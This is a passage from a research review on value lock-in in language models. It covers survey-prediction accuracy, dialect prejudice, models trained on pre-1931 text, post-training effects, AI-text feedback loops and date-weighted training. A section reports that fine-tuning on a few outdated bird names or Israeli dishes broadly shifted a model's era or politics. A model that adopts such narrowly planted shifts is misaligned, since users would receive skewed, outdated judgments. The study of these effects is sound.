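| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 12.4% | 38.9% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 10.3% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.0% | 42.3% | 45.2% |

In the remaining cases, the prediction for each year was closer to the other year's results. Models often gave identical percentages for both years, and when they didn't, they underestimated large changes. For the largest changes, GPT-5.4's predictions typically moved only about a quarter as far as public opinion had.

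Both predictions were closer to the newer year slightly more often than to the older one. If old text dominated, they should usually have been closer to the older year. The results fit better with the averaging described earlier, which would make a model too modern about the past and too old-fashioned about the present. They could also come from a model that has learned a general impression of each country but nothing about how it changed.

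Saha and colleagues also report that undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases, and conclude that the predictions often resemble earlier years. This measure has the same flaw as the lag in years, because a question with several survey years has only one newest year, which random choice would often miss. The researchers' comparison with random choice shows that Llama 3.3 leaned slightly towards recent opinion. Its undated predictions matched the newest survey 55% of the time when there were exactly two survey years (50% by chance) and 36% of the time when there were three or more (31% by chance).

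Models do have some information about how attitudes have changed. Where opinion had shifted most, naming the older year made all six models' predictions for that year more accurate, although the average error fell by only about 0.03. Naming the newer year made little difference. Accuracy also varied by subject. When opinion had shifted strongly, models predicted the direction of change correctly for 94% of questions about family in the International Social Survey Programme, but for only about half of those about democracy, social inequality or work. Democracy was among the subjects the models predicted best when opinion had stayed the same, so a general weakness on the subject doesn't explain the result.

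### Answers that aren't about a particular country

Both of these studies asked models to describe other people. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) came closer to asking for a model's own opinions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They gave models survey questions without naming a country and compared the answers with those of people around the world. The models still had to answer in percentages, so it isn't entirely clear whose opinions the answers represent.

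For the comparison over time, the researchers used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves of the World Values Survey. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed most with the latest wave. This is evidence against value lock-in, but the test covered only countries whose opinions the models already matched about as well as the average human response did. The researchers had used the latest wave for their earlier comparisons, and if they also used it to choose these countries, that choice could have favored the latest wave.

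Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The people who give feedback in post-training live in the present, and developers reward models for answers those people like. Social media and mobile internet have also made recent opinions easier to collect than older ones. On the first explanation, post-training corrects whatever pretraining taught. On the second, no correction is needed, because recent opinions already take up more of the corpus. The researchers didn't test either one. Comparing models before and after post-training on the same questions would help to separate them. (The next section describes experiments that train models on text from a single period.)

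### Stereotypes that resemble those of the 1930s

One study did find attitudes that match a much earlier period. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared models' stereotypes with those in the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in the 1930s that recorded which adjectives people associated with African Americans. When prompts mentioned race openly, the models' associations were closest to those of people today and were more positive overall. When prompts signaled race only through text in African American English, the models' associations with its speakers were closest to the stereotypes of the 1930s.

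The match with the 1930s doesn't show that the models learned these associations from old text. Human stereotypes became more positive over time, so the 1930s results are the most negative on record. The models' hidden associations were even more negative, so they would probably have been closest to the 1930s results whatever their source, just as a country placed too far ahead is closest to the latest survey. The human studies also asked about race rather than dialect, and people today might judge speakers of the dialect more harshly than they would judge African Americans if asked about them directly.

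Quality filters or reward models could also produce a bias against speakers of African American English, even without any text from the 1930s. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in this dialect, leaving it in at most 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

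The prejudice has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations. All of them rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when models compared texts in the two dialects directly. Naming the dialect also strengthened the bias, so models don't always respond more positively when a group is mentioned openly.

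These results matter for value lock-in even if the 1930s comparison doesn't hold up. A model can give an acceptable answer when asked about a group and still judge its members harshly, so surveys of models' stated attitudes would miss these judgments. Models showed a similar inconsistency when they recommended one programming language and then wrote their code in another.

Outdated terms for groups of people might be a better way to look for old norms, because dictionaries and style guides record when the preferred term changed. Researchers could count how often a model uses the older term in its own writing and compare that with how often each term appears in its training data. Current attitudes could explain why a model repeats a stereotype that people still hold, but they could not easily explain its use of a term that most writers have abandoned.

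## Whether models acquire values from dated text in the same way

The derivation that explains why a model repeats an old command applies to values as well as facts. If most writers in a corpus disapprove of married women having jobs, the model minimizes its loss by expressing disapproval at the same rate. Values could still turn out differently in a finished model, because developers deliberately shape them in post-training. Survey comparisons of deployed models can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training, since those models have been through both. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers have to control the dates of its text.

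### Models trained on a single period

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb. According to talkie-lm, the project's model page, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, so differences between the two should come mainly from the text. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and may offend users, but they report no measurements of those values.

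In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) measured some of talkie's values. They took 12 moral questions from old Gallup polls and the US General Social Survey and turned each into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a judgment and a reason. They sampled talkie's answers repeatedly and compared its most common judgment on each question with GPT-5.5's. The two models gave opposite judgments on 10 of the 12. For example, talkie judged interracial marriages "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

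That result probably overstates the typical difference. The researchers deliberately chose contested subjects and drew the General Social Survey questions from a list of those on which opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5's answers often took no side, so the researchers had to force a choice. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, as well as in the age of its training text. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the modern twin would be a better comparison, but no published study seems to have asked it the same questions.

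Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available poll results for the eight Gallup questions. The verdicts matched majority opinion on five, and tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls were all taken after 1930, so some opinions may have changed by then. Also, the people whose writing was preserved in libraries were not typical of the population. The researchers therefore treat talkie as an extension of the written record, not as a sample of what people believed in 1930.

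Users may not keep that distinction in mind. In the main experiment, 121 people talked to talkie and tried to predict its verdicts. Their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among the 119 people who did the same with GPT-5.5, the average rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did use the modern twin, but not to measure attitudes. Its benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for an answer from a particular social position. For example, one asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would judge the British official Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian's real answer credits Indians, while one of the false options, taken from a colonial government report, credits Macaulay.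 The table shows how often each model gave the real answer the highest probability.

| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Writing from a given perspective | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

On questions about perspective, talkie chose the real answer 24.9% of the time, almost twice as often as its twin. The period of the text therefore affects which viewpoints a model can reproduce. But talkie's score is still low, because guessing between one real answer and three to seven false ones would succeed about 13–25% of the time. Underwood and colleagues also point out that people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now, so a model trained on one period doesn't learn a single set of period values.

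Other reports are closer to anecdotes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model, given a neutral opening for a news item, wrote a birth notice. The paper presents these as single samples, so they show that the models can produce antisemitic text but not how often they do. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its classical Chinese model reproduces the sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

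For the study of values, all these models are equivalent to the time-stratified models that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on text up to 2017. Their training text contained few or no later attitudes, so they can't show whether a model trained on both older and later attitudes would favor the older ones. A direct test would vary the proportions of old and new moral judgments in the training text, as Krestnikov did with correct and incorrect mathematics. No published study seems to have done this.

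### Leaks and modern judges

Some later text got into talkie's corpus despite a filter for anachronisms. This can happen when a document has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. As a result, the model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured such leaks by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The post-trained version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When answers didn't need the right year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. The researchers' own model, TypewriterLM, has a 1913 cutoff but had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a library catalog that dated some journals by the year the series began, which let later volumes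 into the training data.

Later values that leak into the training data are harder to find than later events. An answer about the Civil Rights Act obviously draws on text from after 1913, but a tolerant remark could come from a later document or from an unusually tolerant writer of the time. Luo and colleagues note that their tests could miss later social values, because finding them would require prompting the model for particular opinions and judging the answers.

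Post-training can also introduce modern values. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the preferred ones. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behavior less authentic. An earlier version wrote in listicles after training on such feedback.

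It is unknown whether post-training changed talkie's attitudes. The post-trained version did almost as well as the base model on Underwood's questions about perspective, which is mild evidence against a large shift. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie model they used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear whether Claude's preferences could have influenced the moral verdicts.

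TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid this problem by limiting each example answer to words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples, but they had much less opportunity to add their own opinions.

### Adding old text to a modern model

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead started with a modern model, Llama 3. They made a separate model for each century from the 13th to the 21st by continuing Llama 3's pretraining on text from only that century. Doing this at two model sizes produced 18 historical models. Because Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web, these models had seen both old and new attitudes.

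The researchers tested them on 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, grouped into 19 dimensions. This gave each model a list of 19 numbers, $\phi$, based on how likely it was to choose particular answers. They compared two models, $a$ and $b$, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)}{\lVert\phi(a)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(b)\rVert}$$

Models' worldviews tended to be less similar the further apart their centuries were, while their moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty, were highly similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the similarity measure tends to produce high scores because none of the numbers it compares is negative. For example, if one model agrees with two statements 90% and 50% of the time, and another agrees with them 50% and 90% of the time, their similarity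 is still 0.85.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The low frequency of historical text could explain this, because the 38 gigabytes they used are tiny compared with Llama 3's original corpus. They also used another language model to clean the text and translate older English into modern English, which may have removed some of its character. They then fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 example conversations from modern datasets. Although they chose these to be timeless and neutral, they could still have brought back the habits of a modern assistant.

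### Outdated names for birds

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that a much smaller amount of outdated material had a large effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three passes through a set of 208 examples. Each prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and each answer was a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889, and called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention.

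A second dataset used the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia. Fine-tuning on it made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

Frequency alone can't explain this, because 208 bird names don't outnumber the modern text in a pretraining corpus. The researchers' explanation compares two things the model could have learned from the examples $D$. It could answer everything as if it were the 19th century ($H_{\text{all}}$), or do so only when asked about birds ($H_{\text{birds}}$). In Bayesian terms, the relative probability of the two is

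$$\frac{P(H_{\text{all}} \mid D)}{P(H_{\text{birds}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{\text{all}})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{birds}})} \times \frac{P(H_{\text{all}})}{P(H_{\text{birds}})}$$

Both possibilities predict the same bird names, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the examples don't favor either one. The second ratio compares how natural each possibility was for the model before fine-tuning. Its training data included many texts by 19th-century writers, but presumably none by a modern person who writes like a Victorian only when naming birds. The broad change may therefore be easier to learn. Betley and colleagues describe this explanation as speculative, and they have no general way to predict which narrow datasets will cause broad changes.

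They also found that such training can change a model's political opinions. When they fine-tuned a model to name only Israeli dishes, its answers to political questions became partisan in favor of Israel, although the training examples were only about food.

These results suggest another way for a model to acquire outdated values. Fine-tuning on the bird names made GPT-4.1 use knowledge it already had from pretraining, such as how many states there were in 1880, even though OpenAI had since trained it to behave as a modern assistant. Old attitudes could remain available in the same way, and outdated terms in a fine-tuning set might bring them out.

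### Can post-training override the corpus?

Developers choose the examples and feedback used in post-training, so a model's values don't have to match their frequency in the corpus. Often, people compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula:

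$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score the reward model gives an answer. If 90% of people prefer an answer that expresses a current attitude, the formula fits best when that answer scores about 2.2 points higher than the other. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well.

In practice, such feedback may matter less than the example answers that come before it. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions during post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers moved them towards the values in those examples. Later training on widely used preference datasets changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers created datasets in which those answers differed more in values, preference training could override what the models had learned from the examples.

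Liu and colleagues found GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 closest to the latest survey wave. If these models resemble those in *Value Drifts*, recent example answers are at least as likely as human feedback to explain that result. Neither study shows how much older text shaped the models' original values.

Post-training might also miss subjects that developers don't think to include. Stanczak and colleagues argue that reward models capture human values only in the situations that designers or annotators provide. The dialect experiments in the previous section are consistent with this concern. They suggest that a correction can work when a prompt names a racial group but fail when the prompt implies the group only through dialect.

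Other evidence suggests that training can change a model's preferences on subjects the training data doesn't cover. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested several ways of reversing preferences that models had acquired in post-training. In one comparison, further fine-tuning reversed 27% of preferences on topics covered by the training data and 39% on other topics. In another, it reversed 69% and 77%. Methods that left the model's weights unchanged reversed at most 6% on either set of topics. In the bird-names experiment, training also had effects beyond its subject, though not ones a developer would want. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction will affect only its own subject, or that it will affect every related one.

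Post-training data also goes out of date. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic but now accept. Feedback collected in 2019 could have taught a model the earlier attitude even if its pretraining corpus was newer. They note that researchers have worked much more on updating models' factual knowledge than on updating their values.

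### Current values and correct values

A model with up-to-date values could still be wrong. A majority can be mistaken, as the long acceptance of slavery shows, and people today may have moral blind spots too. An older view also isn't wrong just because it is old. Talkie's answer was that the death penalty is justifiable, and many people still agree. Current models don't match everyone's values either. Some participants in Yakura's experiment said GPT-5.5's answers had a liberal bias.

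Qiu and colleagues warn that training on present preferences could entrench present moral errors, because models influence the people who use them. They propose "progress alignment", in which a model learns from history how values change in order to predict future changes. One of their methods extrapolates past trends in preferences and trains the model on the predicted preferences. They compare this with retraining the model on each century's preferences in turn.

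The results were mixed. One test simulated models and people influencing each other over the centuries, with a maximum score of 45. Under one training method, the better version of extrapolation scored 39.0 and simple retraining scored 36.7. Under another method, simple retraining scored 38.6 and extrapolation broke the model. In a test of predicting future values, extrapolation did better than simple retraining under one training method and worse under the other. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The scores are sums of cosine similarities, which tend to be high. The simulated people are the same historical models that reflect past values only to a limited extent.

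A deeper problem with the proposal is that its tests give models more credit for resembling later centuries, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. If a society's values became worse, a model that predicted the decline would score well. Extrapolation also depends on a single course of history, recorded in a collection that is almost entirely in English. It can only extend existing trends, whereas some moral advances introduce new ideas. The researchers recognize this last limitation and suggest AI systems might help with moral philosophy instead.

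It is also unclear who should approve values that people don't yet hold. Stanczak and colleagues would have the public help decide what models optimize for and revise those decisions as values change. This would make the choice more legitimate than relying on a developer's forecast, and it would help keep a model current. But the participants would have today's moral blind spots, which progress alignment is meant to address.

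## Whether model output keeps old practices in place

Language models now write some of the text and code that later models learn from. If a model recommends an old practice because it is common in its training data, people may follow the advice and publish more examples, which the next model then learns from. An opinion piece from vale.rocks, *ai is stifling tech adoption* (2025), argues that models discourage people from using new technologies because their training data includes nothing released after the cutoff. Another opinion piece, AI Focus' *dead framework theory*, suggests that every new web framework now has to compete with a loop that favors React, the established choice. The same process could keep old norms in place, a form of value lock-in.

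The loop has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The old practice fills more of the corpus | Counted in a few cases, otherwise inferred |
| Models recommend it | Measured, with many exceptions |
| People adopt what models recommend | Assumed |
| New text and code repeat it | Amount of AI text measured, but not what it recommends |
| The next model learns it again | AI text does reach training corpora, but its effect on preferences is untested |

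Coding agents make the third step more plausible. A person can ignore a chatbot's advice, but an agent installs the tool it chooses, so the developer adopts it by default. Still, no published study seems to have tracked how a model's recommendations affect what people later use and write.

### How much text models would have to write

The earlier example of the two commands shows when the loop would matter. The old command starts with 10,000 pages. Each year people write 3,000 pages about its replacement and 1,000 more about the old one, so the new command catches up after five years. Suppose that models write a share $m$ of each year's 4,000 pages, that people write the rest in the same three-to-one ratio, and that models are constantly retrained on everything published so far.

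If models always use the more common command, all their pages use the old one. Each year, the new command then gains on it by

$$4000\left[0.75(1-m) - 0.25(1-m) - m\right] = 2000(1-3m)$$

pages. When models write a quarter of the pages, catching up takes 20 years. When they write a third or more, it never happens.

If models instead use each command in proportion to its share of the corpus, they delay the change but can't prevent it. The new command catches up after

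$$t = 2.5\left(3^{1/(1-m)} - 1\right)$$

years, which is about eight years when models write a quarter of the pages and 20 when they write half. Real models could fall anywhere between these cases, or do better than both if they use dates or search.

The share of AI-generated text on the web is already large enough for this to matter. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share among newly written pages is probably higher, because each snapshot also contains many pages from before 2022.

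AI text was least common on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia's. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on these sites, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. A corpus that favors well-connected sites would therefore contain less AI text.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by December 2024 AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to public GitHub projects, and 12% of those from developers in China. The share has probably grown a lot since. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found 16.5 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. Some of that growth could come from tools adding a credit line more often.

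None of these figures measures how often the AI text recommends something outdated. Visokay's estimate also counts a page as AI text if its author knew the current practice and only used a model to tidy the wording.

### What coding agents choose

The best data on the second step come from Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave the coding agent Claude Code open-ended requests such as "i need a database, what should i use" in four new projects. They ran each request three times with each of three models and could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

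Ong's summary of the research, *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, describes a loop much like the one above, in which agents recommend the tools that dominate GitHub and so make them more dominant. Ong acknowledges that Amplifying hasn't measured the whole loop, and some of the company's results point the other way. The table shows choices in one of the four projects, a web application. Jest and the newer Vitest are competing tools for testing code, and Prisma and the newer Drizzle are competing tools for working with databases.

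| Model | Jest | Vitest | Prisma | Drizzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 or 15 responses to five wordings of the same request. In the testing result, Jest accounts for 4% (7) and Vitest for 59% (101) of the same 171 responses, pooled across all models and projects. Ong's summary writes this as "4% → 59%", which is easy to misread as a change over time.

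A later test strengthens the evidence for this shift. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and collected 810 responses. Fable chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. According to Amplifying's results page *Jest*, Fable never made Jest its main choice.

Ong and Vikati suggest that newer models choose newer tools because their training data is more recent. However, Amplifying lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models in the table. Opus 4.6 may have learned from a larger share of recent text, or post-training may have changed its preferences. Sonnet also belongs to a different model line, so its differences from the Opus models may not be due to its age alone.

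Popularity alone doesn't seem to decide the choice, either. Redux, a long-established tool for managing an application's data, was the main choice in none of 88 relevant responses, though the models mentioned it 23 times. But Ong and Vikati didn't count how often each tool appears in training data, and they say they can't tell whether a model favors a tool for its quality or its frequency. Jest, Prisma and Redux aren't deprecated, so these results are more about a preference for established libraries than about outdated practice in the strict sense.

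The range of tools the agents chose also varied by task. For features that update a page in real time, Opus 4.6 chose 14 different options and Sonnet 4.5 chose eight. For automated building and testing, the three models chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 responses. Agents increasingly write the feature themselves instead of choosing an existing tool, doing so in 11% of identifiable choices with Sonnet 4.5 and 21% with Fable 5. This would weaken the loop for established libraries but leave fewer chances for new ones to be adopted.

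### Whether new libraries spread more slowly

If model output did much to keep old practices in place, new libraries should have spread more slowly since coding assistants became common. No published study seems to have measured this directly.

Two studies show why model output might keep old practices in place. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, had five models solve 3,011 programming problems in nine languages and found much higher success rates in mainstream languages than in niche ones. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found similar gaps between competing libraries and argues that these gaps can push developers towards the libraries models handle best. Neither study observed developers switching, and Gu's team says how much AI adds to the advantages popular languages already had is still an open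 question.

Such a loop can also favor a newer option. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that TypeScript overtook Python and the older JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on the site. According to InfoQ's *ai reshapes language choice* (2026), a GitHub employee attributes this to a "convenience loop" in which developers choose what AI handles well, and their code then makes AI better at it. InfoQ adds that several popular frameworks had made TypeScript their default, so AI may not be the main cause.

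Malo and colleagues counted new packages, which measures how many libraries people publish but not how much others use them. On the main Python index, yearly growth in new packages fell from 26% before ChatGPT to 1% between December 2022 and January 2025, then rose to 23% after coding agents arrived. For Rust, growth fell from 39% to 19%, then rose to 123%. The slowdown is consistent with the loop, but the rebound is consistent with it only if most of the new packages go unused. Malo and colleagues cite earlier research that found more new applications but no matching rise in total use.

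Daniotti and colleagues come closer to measuring adoption. They compared the same programmers at different levels of AI use and found that writing 30% of functions with AI was associated with using 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This is evidence against AI narrowing what individual programmers use, although the design can't establish cause. It is weaker evidence on whether recent libraries spread, because a library that is new to a programmer may be ten years old. The data end in 2024, before agents were common.

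Stack Overflow's decline could also make it harder for models to learn new practices. Malo and colleagues report that the site received 986 new questions in September 2026, about 99% fewer than in a typical month of 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT. The site has years of questions and answers about old practices, but a tool released now will get very few. The tool's developers will have to rely on other sources, such as documentation and public code, for the varied explanations that models learn from best.

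### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a loop between people and models, though it concerns beliefs rather than tools. It argues that people and language models can reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one.

Their mathematical model has $N$ agents, one language model and $N-1$ users, that estimate a fixed quantity from noisy measurements. At each step, the language model combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user combines their own measurements with the language model's answer, which gets a weight $\lambda_2$. Users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the language model. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, and the language model then learns from these double-counted beliefs.

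A round trip from the users to the model and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The group fails to reach the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

because borrowed confidence then grows exponentially, while real measurements only accumulate steadily. Errors in the early evidence become permanent. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. At or below the threshold, everyone's estimate converges on the truth.

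A billion users wouldn't automatically cross the threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Nobody has measured these weights for real users. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how fact-checking, or abilities that models acquire without human data, would affect the result. The right answer in their model never changes, so the model only partly applies to outdated practices. It shows how an early mistake could persist, but not whether people would miss a later change.

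The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. The setup made some convergence almost inevitable, because the researchers told agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, but it may reflect how this small model summarizes opinions.

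For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with related concepts on the same branch, and measured the diversity of a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$D = \frac{\log|\mathcal{T}| - \log \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\,|\mathcal{T}|\,/\,|\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log|\mathcal{T}|}$$

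Here $u$ and $v$ are concepts drawn at random from $\mathcal{C}$, and $\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}$ is the smallest branch that contains both. $D$ is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

In the main analysis, the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers expected diversity to start falling faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, because that version would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches they could test. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

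The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The measure also covers the range of subjects people wrote about, which can narrow without anyone changing their mind. It doesn't show whether the remaining views were older ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

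### What works against the loop

A model can learn the current practice in each new training run, but only if people have written enough about it by then. Cipollone and colleagues attribute models' weaker results on newer library versions to a shortage of such writing.

Looking up the current version doesn't require a new model. Sharma and colleagues built a program that looks it up for agents and blocks older ones. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an older one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. If developers publish the resulting code, later models will have more examples of current versions to learn from.

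General web search is a less reliable remedy, because it can return text written by other models. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classified about 10% of the sites in a sample of Bing results as written mostly by language models, compared with 4.3% of randomly chosen Common Crawl sites. Part of the difference is because the Common Crawl sample went back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

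Maintainers can also write for models, by formatting documentation for agents or by putting instruction files in a project. Malo and colleagues found about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md, one common format. Ong points out that a single file in a popular template can steer every project that developers start from it. Such a file could spread a new practice quickly, but if nobody updates it, it could also keep that practice in use after a better one appears.

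## Weighting and ordering training data by date

If an old practice wins because it fills more of the corpus, a developer could make old text count for less. The simplest scheme gives each document a weight that halves every $h$ years:

$$w(a) = 2^{-a/h}$$

Here $a$ is the document's age in years and $h$ is the half-life. With a half-life of five years, a ten-year-old page counts a quarter as much as a new one. The developer can multiply each document's loss by its weight, or sample documents in proportion to their weights. Either way, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches that answer's weighted share of the pages rather than its unweighted share.

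### How short the half-life has to be

In the earlier example, the old command gained 1,000 pages a year for ten years, and then its replacement gained 3,000 pages a year for six months. The old pages are now between 0.5 and 10.5 years old, so the weighted totals are

$$\text{New} = 3000\int_0^{0.5} 2^{-a/h}\,da \qquad \text{Old} = 1000\int_{0.5}^{10.5} 2^{-a/h}\,da$$

The new total is larger when

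$$4 \cdot 2^{-0.5/h} - 2^{-10.5/h} < 3$$

which holds only if the half-life is below about 1.2 years.

| Half-life | New command's share | Weight of a ten-year-old page |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 13% | 100% |
| 10 years | 17% | 50% |
| 5 years | 22% | 25% |
| 2 years | 37% | 3% |
| 1.2 years | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 55% | 0.1% |

With a half-life of 1.2 years, one new page counts more than 300 ten-year-old pages. This does little harm to knowledge that people keep writing about, such as the capital of France. It mostly affects subjects that people covered thoroughly at the time and have seldom mentioned since, such as a minor election, an old library version or a repealed statute that still governs earlier events. Facts about some of these subjects could appear too rarely in the weighted data for a model to learn them.

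Such a short half-life also wastes most of the corpus. If every year contributed the same amount of text, ten and a half years of text would count as much as about 1.7 years of new text. To train for as long as before, the developer would have to show the model the newest pages about six times as often, and a model learns less from repeated pages than from varied ones.

A longer half-life is more realistic for a developer who can accept some delay. If people keep writing 1,000 pages a year about the old command, the new command takes five years to catch up without weighting. With a half-life of three years, it takes about 19 months, and ten-year-old text keeps 10% of its weight.

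The formula also requires the date each page was written. If a developer used download dates instead, an old tutorial that is still online would get almost full weight. The corpus could then look strongly weighted towards the present even though most of its advice was still to use the old command.

### Why training order matters

A developer can also favor newer text by putting it last. The reason is easiest to see in a toy model with a single number, $q$, its probability for the new command. Each page moves $q$ a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1 if it uses the new command, or towards 0 if it uses the old one:

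$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(y - q)$$

A page that the model saw $k$ updates ago then contributes to $q$ with weight $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. This is the same half-life weighting, with age measured in updates instead of years.

Shuffled pretraining ends with updates from random years, so $q$ stays near the raw share of 13%. Sequential pretraining ends with the newest pages, and the last 1,500 all use the new command, so $q$ passes 50% if $\eta$ is more than about 0.05%. A real model has billions of weights and can store different facts in different places, so it may not forget this evenly. But the toy model shows how training order can produce recency bias even when most pages use the old command.

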